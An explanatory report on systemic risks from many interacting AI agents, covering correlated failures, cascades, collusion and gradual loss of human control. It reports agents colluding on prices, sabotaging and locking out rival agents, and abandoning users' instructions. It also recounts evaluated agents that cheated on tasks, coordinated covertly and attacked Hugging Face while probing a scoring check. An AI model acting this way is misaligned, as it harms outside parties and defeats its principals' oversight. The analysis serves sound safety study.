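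One reason AI models share weaknesses is that they were derived from the same parent model. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of models distilled from a common parent tended to have more weaknesses in common than the models they started from. In a small controlled experiment with image classifiers, this overlap grew without any noticeable change in how easy each model was to attack on its own, so testing each model's security separately would have missed it.

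### Who is harmed, and whether people copy the errors

Kim and colleagues also used 20 language models to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every firm, so their exclusion was not necessarily an error.

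Some of the results favoured less variety among models. When the researchers limited each firm to one hire, the applicants who found jobs did best if all firms used the same model, because those it rated highly had several offers to choose from. Firms were least likely to hire the best applicants in that case, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument predicts. But firms did better with the latest model from each developer than with a more varied random selection, because the latest models were more accurate.

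If enough people adopt the errors that AI models share, human judgement could also become less varied. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that three such forecasters are worth 1.3 independent ones, while the formula for the average error gives about 1.2.

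This correlation probably overstates how far the models share flaws, because some events surprise everybody. For example, two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss, although neither forecast is flawed.

Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. He examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were moving towards the truth, and once he allowed for this he found no significant influence from AI.

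The test was weak because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the release with the first ones recorded after the start of February 2023, when few people had built AI into their work. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and far more accurate than the models he tested. The result is a reason not to assume that people copy AI errors automatically, but it is weak evidence about how a busy clerk with no forecast of her own would behave.

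### What a shared model does to the worst years

Variance does not distinguish between a wide spread of small losses and a rare disaster. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) focuses on the disasters by measuring risk as expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

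Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary faults in payment agents cost each of 10,000 companies an average of €1,000 a year. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a bad update that costs every company €100,000. The expected loss is €2,000 per company per year. But years with a bad update make up one fifth of the worst 5% of years, so the average loss per company across that worst 5% is one fifth of €100,000 plus the usual €1,000, or €21,000. Adding more companies does not reduce this figure. If all the losses had independent causes, the average company would lose about €2,000 even in the worst 5% of years.

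Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and detection cannot remove this part of the risk, and that reducing it requires limiting shared dependence before anything goes wrong. For irreversible harm, they claim that no amount of detection can replace prevention. They assume that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it. If a person must approve every large payment, as at the furniture maker, review can prevent some of the harm. Nagaraj and Lee accept that their result is weaker in such cases and has to be defended separately for each system.

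### When one failure causes the next

In a cascade, the important quantity is the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. Call it R. One failure leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. The whole cascade, with expected size T, consists of the first failure and R smaller cascades of the same expected size. So T = 1 + RT, which gives:

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1

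If R is 0.75, one failure leads to an expected total of four, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. A network can therefore become much more fragile while each connection seems to have barely changed.

When R is above 1, the sum has no finite value. With R at 1.5, the expected number of new failures rises from 1.5 at the first step to 2.25 at the second and about 58 at the tenth. Real cascades stop growing when few systems remain to be hit, and some die out early by chance. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result from the study of epidemics for large networks with random connections. If a cascade does not die out early, it reaches a share S of the network, where S = 1 − e^(−RS).

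R is the average number of connections per company multiplied by the chance that a failure passes along each one. If every company has six connections and that chance is 25%, R is 1.5. Among 10,000 companies, a single failure would then have about a 58% chance of setting off a large cascade, which would reach about 5,800 companies. Halving the chance of passing a failure along each connection to 12.5% lowers R to 0.75, which prevents a large cascade and reduces the expected total to four companies.

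Dividing the network into ten isolated groups would limit a cascade that starts in one place to about 580 companies, but it would not help if a bad update or an attacker caused failures in every group at once. An analyst can also easily miss some of the connections. Suppose failures spread with an R of 0.75 through shared software and an R of 0.5 through messages in which one agent persuades another to take a harmful action. Either channel alone is below the threshold, but under Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions the two R values add up to 1.25, which is above it.

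A shared cause and a cascade can also make each other worse. If a bad update stops 100 companies and R is 0.75, about 400 will fail in total. R might even rise above 1 once the banks have no more emergency loans to give, because each missed payment is then more likely to cause another company to fail.

Agents can fail together even when they have no model in common. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that partly copy the average behaviour of their peers. If each copies 20% of that average, the group's harm is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times what it would be without copying. If stress makes every agent copy 60% at once, the multiplier doubles to 2.5. Using different models would not prevent this, because the shared cause is the stress.

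No experiment has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models replaced finance professionals in a test of herding. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But when the researchers told them to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the cases where doing so was profitable. How much agents copy one another therefore depends partly on their owners' instructions.

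### The Flash Crash of 2010

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) estimated how strongly price changes provoked further price changes in the years up to the Flash Crash. They analysed over 24 million price changes in a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They treated each change as a response either to outside news or to earlier price changes, much as seismologists separate earthquakes from aftershocks. Their "branching ratio" is equivalent to R, and measures the average number of further price changes that each change directly triggers.

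They estimated that outside information drove about 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 onwards. R, the share driven by earlier price changes, therefore rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The expected number of price changes resulting from each one caused by outside information, including that first change, rose from about 1.4 to more than 3.3. On 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, the price changed as many as 194 times in one second, compared with an average of about 1.5 times per second in 2008.

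Researchers disagree about how best to estimate the ratio, as the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains. The ratio also counts price changes regardless of size, so a high value indicates strong feedback but not how far prices will fall.

The crash could be an example of either mechanism. Ross and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting alike, which is a shared cause. Filimonov and Sornette model trades that provoke further trades, which is a cascade. Both may have happened, and the pattern of prices alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Nagaraj and Lee expect supervisors to have the same difficulty telling whether AI agents failed together because they influenced one another or because they shared a hidden weakness. The distinction matters because a pause in trading can interrupt a cascade but does not repair a fault in every trader's software.

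### From markets to other sectors

The formulas for the average error and for cascades hold in any sector that meets their assumptions, but ρ and R have to be measured separately in each one. Ross and colleagues took their values from trading scenarios, and they say it is an open question whether the same pattern appears elsewhere. In an appendix, they sketch how hospitals' billing agents and insurers' auditing agents might drive each other to extremes, but they report no data for this. All the numbers in Nagaraj and Lee's monograph are illustrative, including those in its medical and software examples.

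The simulated markets are limited evidence even about finance. They contained one share, whose true value the researchers set, and left out most of the ways in which real traders adapt and real institutions intervene. The finding that false commentary made prices five to seven times less accurate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a real stock exchange, let alone a hospital. But the simulations do suggest a pathway to look for elsewhere, in which many agents trust the same source and it is wrong. For example, the assistants in 5,000 pharmacies could all consult the same faulty dosing table.

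In a market, one trader's mistake can offset another's because both affect the same price, but a pharmacy's overdose in one town does not offset an underdose in another. If the error rate stays the same, a stronger correlation between pharmacies' errors does not change the expected number of poisoned children, but it bunches the cases together, which can overwhelm hospitals. It may also make the fault easier to notice and correct, because the same mistake appears in many places at once.

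## How can interacting AI systems and people cause harm that none of them intends?

In the late-payment squeeze, small suppliers go bankrupt even though every agent works and every company follows its contracts. The harm requires neither a shared flaw nor a failure that spreads. It is an example of *emergent behaviour*, which is group behaviour that nobody can predict by studying the members one at a time. To find such harms, an analyst has to examine what each agent is trying to get from the others and how it responds to their actions.

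### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two models that had to decide how cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on American rules, which require cars to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which in their set-up required cars to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

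In a *conflict*, agents have partly different goals and reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This broad definition covers overfishing as well as war. In the GovSim simulations, language models fished from a shared lake, grazed animals on a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Researchers tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. The late-payment squeeze is also a conflict in this sense, since small suppliers lose and a typical company gains nothing overall.

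*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms people outside the group. The standard example is a group of sellers who keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but not conflict or collusion. Those two problems may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want.

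They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete. All the examples below are invented except the one about Amazon.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't. | A seller's agent knows that a used van is sound, but the buyer's agent cannot check and refuses to buy it. |
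| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves. | Most purchasing agents switch to one supplier directory, and an error in it now reaches all of them. |
| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour some kinds of behaviour. | Companies keep the negotiating agents that win most often, and these are the ones that bluff. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops. | In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. |
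| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe. | Two delivery agents could save fuel by sharing a lorry, but neither relies on the other to turn up. |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. | Several agents each do a harmless-looking task, and together the tasks amount to a break-in. |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open up new kinds of attack. | A hostile message tricks one agent into forwarding it to the next. |

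Correlated failures among copies of one model come under network effects in this scheme.

### A pricing game

Two online shops sell the same desk lamp, which they each buy wholesale for €10. Every day 100 people buy a lamp from whichever shop is cheaper, as long as it costs no more than €16. If the prices are equal, each shop gets half the customers. Prices are in whole euros. Each shop has an AI agent that sets its price every morning. The agent can see what the other shop charged the day before and has been told to earn as much as possible for its own shop over the year.

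| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit | Buyers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €11 | €11 | €50 | €50 | €1,100 |
| €16 | €11 | €0 | €100 | €1,100 |
| €16 | €16 | €300 | €300 | €1,600 |
| €16 | €15 | €0 | €500 | €1,500 |
| €15 | €15 | €250 | €250 | €1,500 |

Suppose both shops start at €11. Neither can gain by undercutting the other, because a lamp sold at €10 earns nothing. One day A's agent tries €16 and sells no lamps, which costs the shop €50.

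The next morning, B's agent could stay at €11 and earn €100, or match the new price of €16 and earn €300. It could also charge €15, take every customer and earn €500. But A's agent would see the lower price and match it a day later, which would leave each shop with €250. Compared with charging €16, B would gain €200 on the first day and lose €50 on every later day. By the sixth day it would be worse off. So B's agent charges €16, and for the same reason neither agent changes its price again.

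Buyers now pay €500 a day more than before, although the agents have exchanged no messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. A manager who checked A's records would find that the agent had tried a higher price, seen that the other shop charged the same, and kept it. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to attribute intent to such software, and that existing laws may not cover what it does.

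High prices are easier to sustain when the agents react quickly and there are few sellers. If A took a month to notice that B had cut its price, B would gain €200 a day for 30 days, or €6,000, and it would take another 120 days for B's losses to cancel this out. With eight shops charging €16, each earns €75 a day. A shop that cut its price to €15 would gain €425 on the first day and lose €12.50 a day afterwards, so it would take more than a month for the losses to cancel out the gain.

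### What pricing agents have done

Many German petrol stations began using pricing software in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise, this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They regard this as strong evidence that the software learned to collude. But station owners chose whether to adopt the software, so other changes at the same stations might explain part of the increase.

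Those programs were simpler than today's agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with between three and eight Claude agents. All the agents had the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers. This is the same pathway as in the lamp market. Anthropic does not give the number of runs or say how much more buyers paid, so the experiment is evidence that agents can collude this way, but not of how much it costs buyers.

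Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether it helps to tell agents not to collude. They simulated a market where two sellers choose how much of each product to make. The sellers could collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faced little competition for its own. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, with six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies.

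With no rules against collusion, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. Under the third set of rules, a separate program monitored the market's public results and imposed penalties that the researchers had announced in advance. Severe collusion fell to five of 90 runs (5.6%).

The researchers were testing their own system, and a market with two sellers is the easiest kind to police. The comparison is still useful because the ban and the penalties act at different levels. A company can put a ban in its agent's instructions, but only someone who can see the whole market can detect that two sellers have divided it up.

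### When a group knows less than its members

Agents with a common goal can also fail because they do not share what they know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or properties. For example, all four agents might know that a building is cheap and close to the motorway, while each knows about a different fault in it. One fault might be tolerable, but four together rule the building out, and the agents will still buy it if they discuss only what they all know.

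The researchers ran 400 such decisions for each model. Groups of agents based on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups based on the other models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts all the agents shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so testing each agent's reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

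Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that making agents more willing to believe one another could be dangerous. An agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

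More trust would help in the first experiment but cause harm in the second. Anthropic points out that people do not have one general level of trust. They rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe about what, and agents have few equivalents so far.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning that the others existed. The instructions were ordinary, but they conflicted, so only one copy could succeed. The researchers watched 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

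Every model soon treated the other agents as deliberate opponents. The agents shut down one another's work, locked one another out of the shared machine and wrote hostile software that copied itself. In most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the fight never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked out the rest. In many truces, the agents removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide.

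Greater ability does not fully explain this difference, since Anthropic found that its most capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace. A truce can also go against the users' wishes. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. Any fair settlement would have disappointed two of the three users, but those users had no say in how the agents chose the winner.

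In a milder experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity. Without any other way to coordinate, they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent trying to get its own job done has good reason to check often, but this doesn't help when every other agent does the same.

### The attack on Hugging Face

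In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack arose during an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity skills. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research describe the attack after examining OpenAI's records.

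OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Unnoticed errors had made some of their tasks impossible. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and in doing so discovered that they could exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

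The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers that the scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not put this check in place. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist, and in doing so harmed a company that had no part in the evaluation.

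The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of these. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the group. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

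In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the attack was collusion and also showed emergent agency. It is a less clear case of unintended harm than the lamp market. No person wanted the attack, but many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that it went beyond their task and joined anyway.

It is unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that agents justified the attack by pointing out that their peers were already taking part. He argues that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. But he also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents were therefore not a random sample of those OpenAI started, and the group may have encouraged behaviour that had begun without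 it.

The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the evaluation and used models that were less inclined than usual to refuse cybersecurity tasks. METR's figures are approximate because the records were incomplete and too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without permission, but not how often this would happen in companies that keep their monitoring on.

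Training agents to cooperate less is not a simple remedy, because a developer who reduces one of the three kinds of failure may increase another. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes part of the problem to training in which agents learn to take instructions from a coordinating agent. Anthropic had the opposite problem. After it trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated contest between businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out.

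### People as part of the group

Most groups of agents include people who read, approve or act on what the agents produce. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, bring together research on such groups in medicine, journalism, education, defence and office work. They present no new data but find that similar problems recur across these fields.

One problem is over-reliance, where people accept an AI system's advice without checking it, often because it is fluent and sounds confident. The reverse also happens when people see one obvious mistake and stop using a system that is usually right. Attempts to correct these problems can backfire. If a hospital adds detailed explanations to help doctors judge an AI system's advice, an overloaded doctor may have no time to read them and may trust the advice more because it comes with an explanation. If the hospital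 adds warnings, she may learn to dismiss them.

Reviewers also run out of time. At the furniture maker, a person must approve every payment above €5,000. Suppose the agent prepares 40 such payments a day and a clerk spends 12 minutes on each, which fills an eight-hour day. If 1% of the payments are wrong and the clerk misses one error in 20, then one wrong payment gets through about every 50 working days.

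The company then grows, and the agent prepares 240 large payments a day. If the clerk still spends 12 minutes on each, 200 are left over every evening, and after a month of 20 working days she is 100 days behind. Her manager, who is getting calls from suppliers, asks her to go faster. At two minutes each she can finish them all, but she misses half the errors, so 1.2 of the 2.4 wrong payments a day get through. Payments have risen sixfold and undetected errors sixtyfold.

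Nobody in this example has done anything foolish. The agent is as accurate as before, the manager has cleared the backlog, and the clerk is working as fast as anyone could. Hiring five more clerks would solve the problem but use up much of what the agent was supposed to save. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) separates failures in governance practices from failures in how agents interact, and the furniture maker's approval rule would be a governance failure.

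The agent and the clerk may also adapt to each other. Suppose the developer treats the clerk's approvals as a sign of quality and uses them to train the next version of the agent. Requests that express doubt take longer to resolve, and a hurried clerk sends more of them back, so the new version expresses fewer doubts. The clerk then sees fewer problems, concludes that the agent has improved and checks less. Approval rates rise throughout but become a worse measure of whether the payments are right. There is some evidence for the first half of this loop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive.

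What people and models write can also become their later input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles, each time in a new style, and checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A newsroom that rewrites another site's rewritten story adds another step to such a chain, even if its editor finds nothing wrong with the version she sees.

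It is hard to say how strong these effects are in ordinary workplaces. Spiro's forecasters showed no clear sign of copying the models' errors, but they were experts. The office clerk with a queue of payments is a more worrying case, but there is less evidence about it.

### Could general intelligence first appear in a group?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this range of abilities may appear first in a group of narrower agents, which it calls "patchwork AGI".

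Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no single agent could. They think such groups make economic sense because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. If specialised agents are cheaper and can find and pay one another easily, companies will connect more and more of them.

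This would be a problem for the capability thresholds that developers use. A developer tests its own model, finds it below the threshold and releases it. Other companies then combine it with agents that have the capabilities it lacks. The combination may exceed the threshold even though no developer has tested it, and the moment it did so would not be obvious. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay closely connected over time.

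They recommend four layers of protection: the design of the markets where agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Under the first and most unusual, agents would trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check their output before it affected the real world.

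Tomašev and colleagues rely on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated, which is unlikely if AI systems based on the same model do both the monitoring and the trading.

The hypothesis itself is open to doubt because it depends on groups keeping an advantage over the best single model. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states the opposing view in its title. Anthropic's results on software flaws are mixed. A group of 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. But the group searched more widely, and in the parts of the code that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the same effort.

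Other work supports the hypothesis. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. After tests in fields including mathematics, finance and computer hardware design, the paper concludes that better coordination rules, like stronger models, can make a group more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also achieved more together than alone, although nobody had designed their division of labour.

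Another difficulty is that the patchwork may include people, and a group that can ask a human expert for help with anything is generally capable in a trivial sense. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the deciding factor is who sets the goals. They would still call a group patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its AI agents decide what to pursue and hire people only for narrow tasks.

Even someone who accepts the hypothesis could object to the controlled market on practical grounds. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate within hours. Human checks on everything that leaves the market would create a backlog like the furniture maker's, but much larger. Companies would be tempted to use agents outside the market, where the agents could act faster. The pricing experiments also show that a market can itself encourage collusion, so this one would need enforced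 penalties like those Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested.

### From a few dozen agents to millions

Anthropic's experiments involved between three and 80 agents at a time, usually copies of one model. The company expects agents in real use to behave in more varied ways, because they will have different histories and will not all be based on Claude. This variety might make the collusion it observed harder to sustain, but collusion might also be easier in real use because agents could watch one another's prices for years instead of a few rounds.

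A small group also lacks the structure of a large one. Eighty agents form 3,160 possible pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Most of those pairs will never interact, so the outcome depends on which ones do. In the cascade model, most cascades stay small when R is 0.9, but when R is 1.1 a cascade can bring down about 1,800 of 10,000 companies. A test with eight agents would show little difference between the two, because the cascade would run out of agents after a few steps.

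Researchers can simulate very large groups if they simplify the agents' behaviour. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of up to a million connected agents, in which a single manipulated image spread hostile instructions through routine exchanges. The number of steps the instructions needed to spread grew only with the logarithm of the group's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, 20 steps would reach a million. Such a simulation can show how fast a known attack could travel, but it can't reveal kinds of behaviour that the researchers left out of their simplified agents.

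Testing can also miss rare failures. If 120 test episodes pass without a certain kind of accident, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million interactions a day, that rate would mean 25,000 accidents daily. Even a failure that occurred once in 100,000 interactions would happen ten times a day, and researchers would need about 300,000 test episodes without that failure to rule out a higher rate.

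In one less artificial test, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, both as ordinary users and as attackers, with agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to files. Such a study can uncover failures that nobody thought to simulate. However, specialists looking for weaknesses do not behave like the general public, so the number of failures they find does not indicate how many occur in daily use.

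The Gradient Institute recommends testing in stages, each exposing the agents to slightly more serious consequences than the last. It also recommends combining simulations with deliberate attacks and data from real operation. A company can do this with its own agents and stop if the results are bad, but nobody has the authority to run the stages in order, or to stop between them, for agents that belong to thousands of companies.

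## How could ordinary use of AI erode human influence?

A town council starts using an AI system to sort residents' letters. It works well, so a year later the system drafts the replies too, then recommends which roads to repair, and later writes the budget. Councillors check the first budgets line by line. Ten years on, they sign them without checking, because the budgets are sound and nobody at the town hall still knows how to write one. Residents still vote, but the people they elect can change very little.

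The councillors lost control without an attack or a malfunction, and no single event marks when it happened. Several researchers have built threat models in which whole societies lose control in a similar way. They disagree about what drives the change and whether it ends in a sudden collapse.

### Structural risk

Analysts used to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as the person who misused a system or the fault that made it misbehave. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the pressures on people and how those pressures in turn affect the technology.

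One example is the European railway network before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped start and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them.

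Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking whether the danger would stay about the same if one person or organisation behaved differently. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The late-payment squeeze is a structural risk in this sense, because no single company could end it by paying sooner.

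AI can create such pressures without directly causing the harm. If it helped one country to track another's nuclear submarines, the second country might feel it had to strike early in a crisis, even if neither side used an AI weapon. Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad.

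The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, and many harms are similarly mixed. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Analysts may therefore do better to look for structural causes of every harm than to put some harms in a separate class.

### Early accounts of a slow loss of control

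In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", at the expense of what they really want. The town council, for example, might judge its system by the number of complaints it closes. The system could raise that number by making complaints harder to file, and the council's figures would improve while the roads got worse. In the second, training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence, which is closer to the power-seeking threat model.

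In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to reverse the change. He imagined a society that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. The society would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to replace it. Only the second reason requires AI systems that resist. A council that has lost its budget staff is stuck even if its AI systems don't resist, because it has no one else to do the work.

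Also in 2021, Andrew Critch described what he called "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to the same result whichever companies or people take part. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its place. Critch and Russell later described one such process, a "production web", in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the companies supply one another and need neither human workers nor human customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

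### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned these ideas into a general argument about the economy, culture and the state. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
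3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause a loss in the others.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, permanently and everywhere, and might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

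The influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A town hall clerk who reads about a flooded street may phone the resident without being told to. A building inspector who lives in the town may refuse to approve an unsafe block of flats. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers who will obey.

Governments also need revenue. Suppose wage taxes supply €60 of every €100 a government raises. If half of all workers go on strike for a month, the government loses 30% of that month's revenue. If wage taxes later supply only €5 of every €100, and taxes on AI companies supply the other €95, the same strike costs the government 2.5%. Citizens can still vote, but the government has much less to fear from ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less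 responsive to their citizens.

People have influence in the economy because they earn and spend money. In the US, pay for labour equals about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people could move into more complex ones, but AI may compete with them across nearly all mental work. Companies that insist on close human oversight could then lose business to faster rivals. The change can also begin before AI is good enough to do a job. If students expect AI to replace interpreters, fewer will train as interpreters, and employers will have more reason to use AI.

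Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. This would be hard to recognise as a catastrophe because growth, incomes and public services might all be improving. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food, although the economy is producing more than ever.

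The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves. The paper's example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney has done little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

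Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep one another in check, because a remedy in one can shift the problem to another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This makes up for lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power would weaken the government's hold, but it would also make government decisions more vulnerable to anyone who can sway public opinion.

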